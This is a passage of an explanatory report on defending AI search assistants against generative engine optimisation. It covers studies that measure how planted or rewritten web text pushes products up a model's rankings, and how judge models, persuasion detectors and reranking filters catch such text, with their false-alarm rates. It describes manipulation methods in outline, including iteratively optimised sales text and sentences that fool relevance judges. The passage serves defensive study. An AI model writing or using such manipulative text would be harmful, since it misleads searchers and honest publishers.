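Zhang and colleagues considered three defences. The simplest is to ignore sites where anyone can post. This stops attacks through those sites, but publishers can still plant text on sites that are missing from the list of ignored sites. Zhang and colleagues also say this defence makes the reports worse, although the measured score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The average report cited 13 sources instead of 15. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand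 experience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Another defence is to screen the retrieved text. Many filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly (high perplexity), because some attacks use strings of gibberish. The planted sentences were more predictable than real people's comments, so this filter would have discarded the real comments first. A language model could instead read each snippet, which would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it checked only user-written pages, and 33% to 61% if it checked everything. Search Engine Journal reports that the researchers tried this, but they only calculated how many calls it would add.

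The last defence is to inspect the finished report. Manipulated reports differed from clean reports on the same question by only a sentence or two. Checking whether each recommended company exists would catch an invented restaurant, but not a real one that had paid for praise.

People may do better than any of these filters. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements realised they were already a target and changed how they moderate posts.

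### Filters that read each page

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, measured how well a language model can recognise manipulated text. They gave a ranking model lists of up to ten items, mostly products, and altered one item's description by one of 15 methods. They tried each list in ten random orders and compared the item's typical rank before and after:

gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

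A gain of 1 means the item rose from last place to first. The strongest method gained 0.18, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. It used a language model to propose sales text, tried each version on the ranking model and refined the best ones.

A second model, the judge, then estimated how likely each description was to contain text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Given one text from the strongest method and one original, the judge scored the manipulated one higher 95% of the time. A search company, however, has to judge each page on its own, so it needs a cut-off score. The researchers set the cut-off so that the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions.

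| How the researchers altered the description | Gain | Share the judge flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the judge and a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials, text by a Llama model | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Repeated trials, text by a Qwen model | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite that combines several styles | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
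| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Text optimised with access to a model's inner workings (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The judge fully removed the weakest method but missed most of the edits in several stronger ones. The combined rewrite kept most of its gain because the judge mainly flagged edits that hadn't worked. The keyword filter, which matches phrases such as "top choice", caught 74% of the combined rewrites. Using both filters reduced every gain further but wrongly flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

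The cut-off also has to suit the material. One that was set to flag 5% of honest descriptions, based on four collections of items, flagged 43% of honest descriptions in a fifth collection.

Not all of these figures measure failure. An honest shop might adopt an authoritative tone, and Nimase and colleagues class the tactic as white-hat, so a filter may be right to ignore it. The results for repeated trials are more worrying, and they could get worse if someone wrote text to fool the judge, which nobody in the study tried to do. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamber and Lin in which inserted sentences fooled language models that judge relevance. But the judge in the repeated trials was a small model from 2024, and a search company could use a much better one.

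#### Looking for an argument

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model look more narrowly for text that argues for a product instead of describing it. In one of their examples, a listing for a car engine hose described a buyer who had tried several brands, named two rivals and complained about them. The added text moved the hose from tenth place to first.

Their judge gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. Its instructions give an honest and a manipulative example of each. For popularity, a star rating with the number of reviews should score low, while "everyone is switching" should score high. In practice, the system flags a text when any device scores at least 0.8. Two simpler checks look for gibberish and for text stuffed with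 words from the query.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 attacks. Half added a chain of reasoning that favoured the product, and half added invented customer reviews. The system flagged 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three. Rewriting or shortening every text before ranking stopped a similar share, but pushed at least 4% of honest items out of the top three. The system pushed out 0.6%. It also records why it flagged a text, so a seller could appeal.

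The filter caught 97.5% and 100% of the two kinds of attack on Amazon listings, but only 50% and 77% on passages from ordinary web pages, which AI search depends on. The 1.2% error rate may not hold for web pages either, since more than four in five of the honest texts were product listings. A magazine that has tested five hoses will also describe its trials and name the ones that leaked, so the filter could mistake its review for an attack. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the filter, and a seller who did could make the same claims more subtly.

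#### Rewrites that keep the facts

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses pages that someone has rewritten to suit AI search without changing the facts. These pages contain no false claims or hidden instructions, and the statistics and quotations in them are also common in good pages. Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", which leaves a filter with little to detect.

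Their system, GEO Defender, acts at two steps. The first is reranking. The researchers trained a small program on sets of three pages: an original, its rewritten version, and another honest page on the same question. The program learns to place both honest pages above the rewritten one. The training also penalises it for changing the order of the two honest pages, so that it doesn't learn to favour one of them.

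In the second step, the model writes the answer using guidelines that another model compiles by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. The guidelines describe signs of manipulation, as well as honest pages that look suspicious but should stay.

Across seven kinds of rewriting and five models, GEO Defender cut the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the answers kept 94.12% of their use of honest evidence. It needed only 36 training examples.

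This is an impressive reduction, but it may protect competing publishers more than searchers, who lose little when the model reads a rewritten page with the same facts as the original. The filter might also demote pages rewritten for clarity, including those that follow the provider's own advice, such as Bing's recommendation to put essential information near the top.

### When most alarms are false

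As with Panda, even an error rate of 1.2% matters when most pages are honest. Suppose an AI search system retrieves 100,000 different pages, and publishers have manipulated 1,000 of them. At the rates Yu and colleagues report, the filter would catch about 929 of the manipulated pages. It would also flag 1.2% of the 99,000 honest pages, or 1,188, so more than half of the pages it flagged would be honest.

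The table repeats the calculation for other shares of manipulated pages. Its last column uses the figures for the judge from GEO-BENCH, which had a 6% error rate and caught 60% of the texts from the Llama version of the strongest method.

| Manipulated pages | False alarms, SCI-Defense | False alarms, GEO-BENCH judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 91% |
| 5% | 20% | 66% |
| 20% | 5% | 29% |

In the GEOHUNTER test, 4.5% of the pages that assistants cited came from the paid network, so the middle row may be realistic for questions that vendors target. For questions that interest no advertiser, the share is presumably much lower, which would make the alarms much less reliable.

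Wrongly flagging a page does little harm if the system only moves it down for one search, but far more if it removes the whole site. Even a small error rate affects many searches. If a system checks ten legitimate pages for every search and its mistakes are independent, a 1.2% error rate means it will wrongly flag at least one page in 11% of searches. A 6% error rate raises that to 46%. A provider could use the filter only where manipulation is profitable, such as on questions about which product to buy, but those are also the questions where legitimate pages sound most like advertising.

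### Judging publishers by coordination

A provider could instead look across many articles from the same publisher, and across publishers, for patterns that can't be seen in a single article. For example, several accounts might use the same title template, praise the same obscure company on the same day, or copy one another's text across sites.

Checking more articles from each account makes errors rarer. Suppose a provider runs the 1.2% filter on 20 articles from each account and flags the account only if at least three look manipulated. If the errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.17% of honest accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are dishonest, that is about 167 honest accounts. The provider would also catch almost every dishonest account, even if only five of each account's 20 articles were advertising. The share of flags that were false alarms would fall from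 56% to 14%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an honest author with a pushy style would trigger the filter repeatedly.

Google already uses evidence of this kind for some other offences. When its reviewers examine third-party content on an established site, they check whether the same text appears elsewhere. Its rule on mass-produced pages also covers people who create several sites to hide how much they publish.

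Honest publishers coordinate too. Newspapers print the same agency report, and reviewers publish on the same morning because a manufacturer has asked them to wait until then. Google's policies explicitly allow wire services and syndicated news. A provider would have to recognise these arrangements, but a vendor could imitate them by sending its articles out as press releases.

This method would also miss anyone who works alone, such as a company that ranks itself first on its own blog or someone who adds one sentence to a Reddit thread. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a single article sometimes got into AI answers, so a careful vendor could escape detection by using one account per client and changing the wording each time. That would cost more, especially if the vendor had to build a believable history for each account.

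Even when a provider finds a network, closing its accounts one at a time would probably work about as poorly as seizing counterfeiters' web addresses, which the sellers soon replaced. Penalising the company that the articles promote would be harder to evade, since a company can't easily change its name, but it would let anyone harm a competitor by planting praise for it, much as people could once buy bad links to a rival's site. Ignoring the articles is safer, although it leaves the company free to try again.

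### Disclosure law

Regulators can find out who paid for a manipulated page, which search companies usually can't do. Laws on hidden advertising in China, the United States and the European Union already cover much of what GEO vendors sell.

China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise an advertisement, and bars the media from presenting advertisements as news reports. Internet advertising rules that took effect in May 2023 also require an "advertisement" label on reviews and accounts of personal experience that promote a product and include a way to buy it. An article written for a chatbot can avoid the labelling rule by leaving out the purchase link, because the chatbot only has to repeat the brand's name. The duty to make advertisements recognisable still applies, but a publisher who breaks it can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, about the price of three of the most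 expensive three-month GEO subscriptions.

Chinese authorities also published a bulletin against GEO marketing around September 2026, but the paid network in the GEOHUNTER study kept publishing.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) guidelines on endorsements call for clear disclosure of any payment that readers wouldn't expect. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and bans companies from running review sites that pose as independent while covering their own products. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. A list on a company's own blog is probably legal if readers can see whose blog it is, even if an AI answer later leaves that out.

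The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans paid editorial content that hides the payment. It also requires search services to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. The disclosure rule concerns payments to the search service, but GEO clients pay a vendor, who may pay a news site, so the AI provider has received no payment to disclose.

Labels would make a provider's job easier, because software can exclude an article marked as advertising or mention that it is an advertisement, though the vendors who cause the most trouble are the least likely to add them. Enforcement would probably work best against the clients, most of which are real businesses with something to lose. But regulators would need payment records to show that a client had ordered the articles, and they could hardly collect these for hundreds of thousands of placements.

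### Do providers want to stop it?

Providers have a commercial reason to keep manipulated pages out of their answers, because people who stop trusting an assistant can easily switch to another. Perplexity, an AI search company, began phasing out advertisements in late 2025. Its executives feared that ads would leave users "doubting everything", according to *Perplexity joins anti-ad camp as AI companies battle over trust and revenue* (Hart, 2026). Hidden promotion could do the same damage without earning the provider any money.

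A provider that sells advertisements has a further reason to keep manipulated pages out, because GEO vendors compete with it. In the earlier example, a mention in an AI answer was worth $6,000 a month to a water filter company. If a $520 subscription could secure that mention for three months, the company would have little reason to buy an advertisement beside the answer.

Providers also have reasons to do little about manipulation. People notice when a results page is full of junk, but a manipulated recommendation looks like any other, so few users will complain or leave. Checking every page costs money, and wrongly excluding a page removes a source that might have improved the answer.

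Advertising can also weaken a provider's motive to keep manipulated pages out. A company that loses its place in an answer to a manipulator may buy an advertisement to win customers back, which earns the provider money. OpenAI has adopted advertising, while Anthropic has promised not to. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* describes a question about one brand that produced a rival's advertisement, inviting the user to look beyond that brand. This is a single example from a marketing agency that sells advice on such advertising, but it shows that a competitor's advertisement can appear beside an answer that recommends a brand.

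A provider can also have a conflict of interest when it owns sites that its assistant cites. Baidu, for example, would lose visitors if its assistant stopped citing its own publishing platform, where the paid network in the GEOHUNTER study was active.
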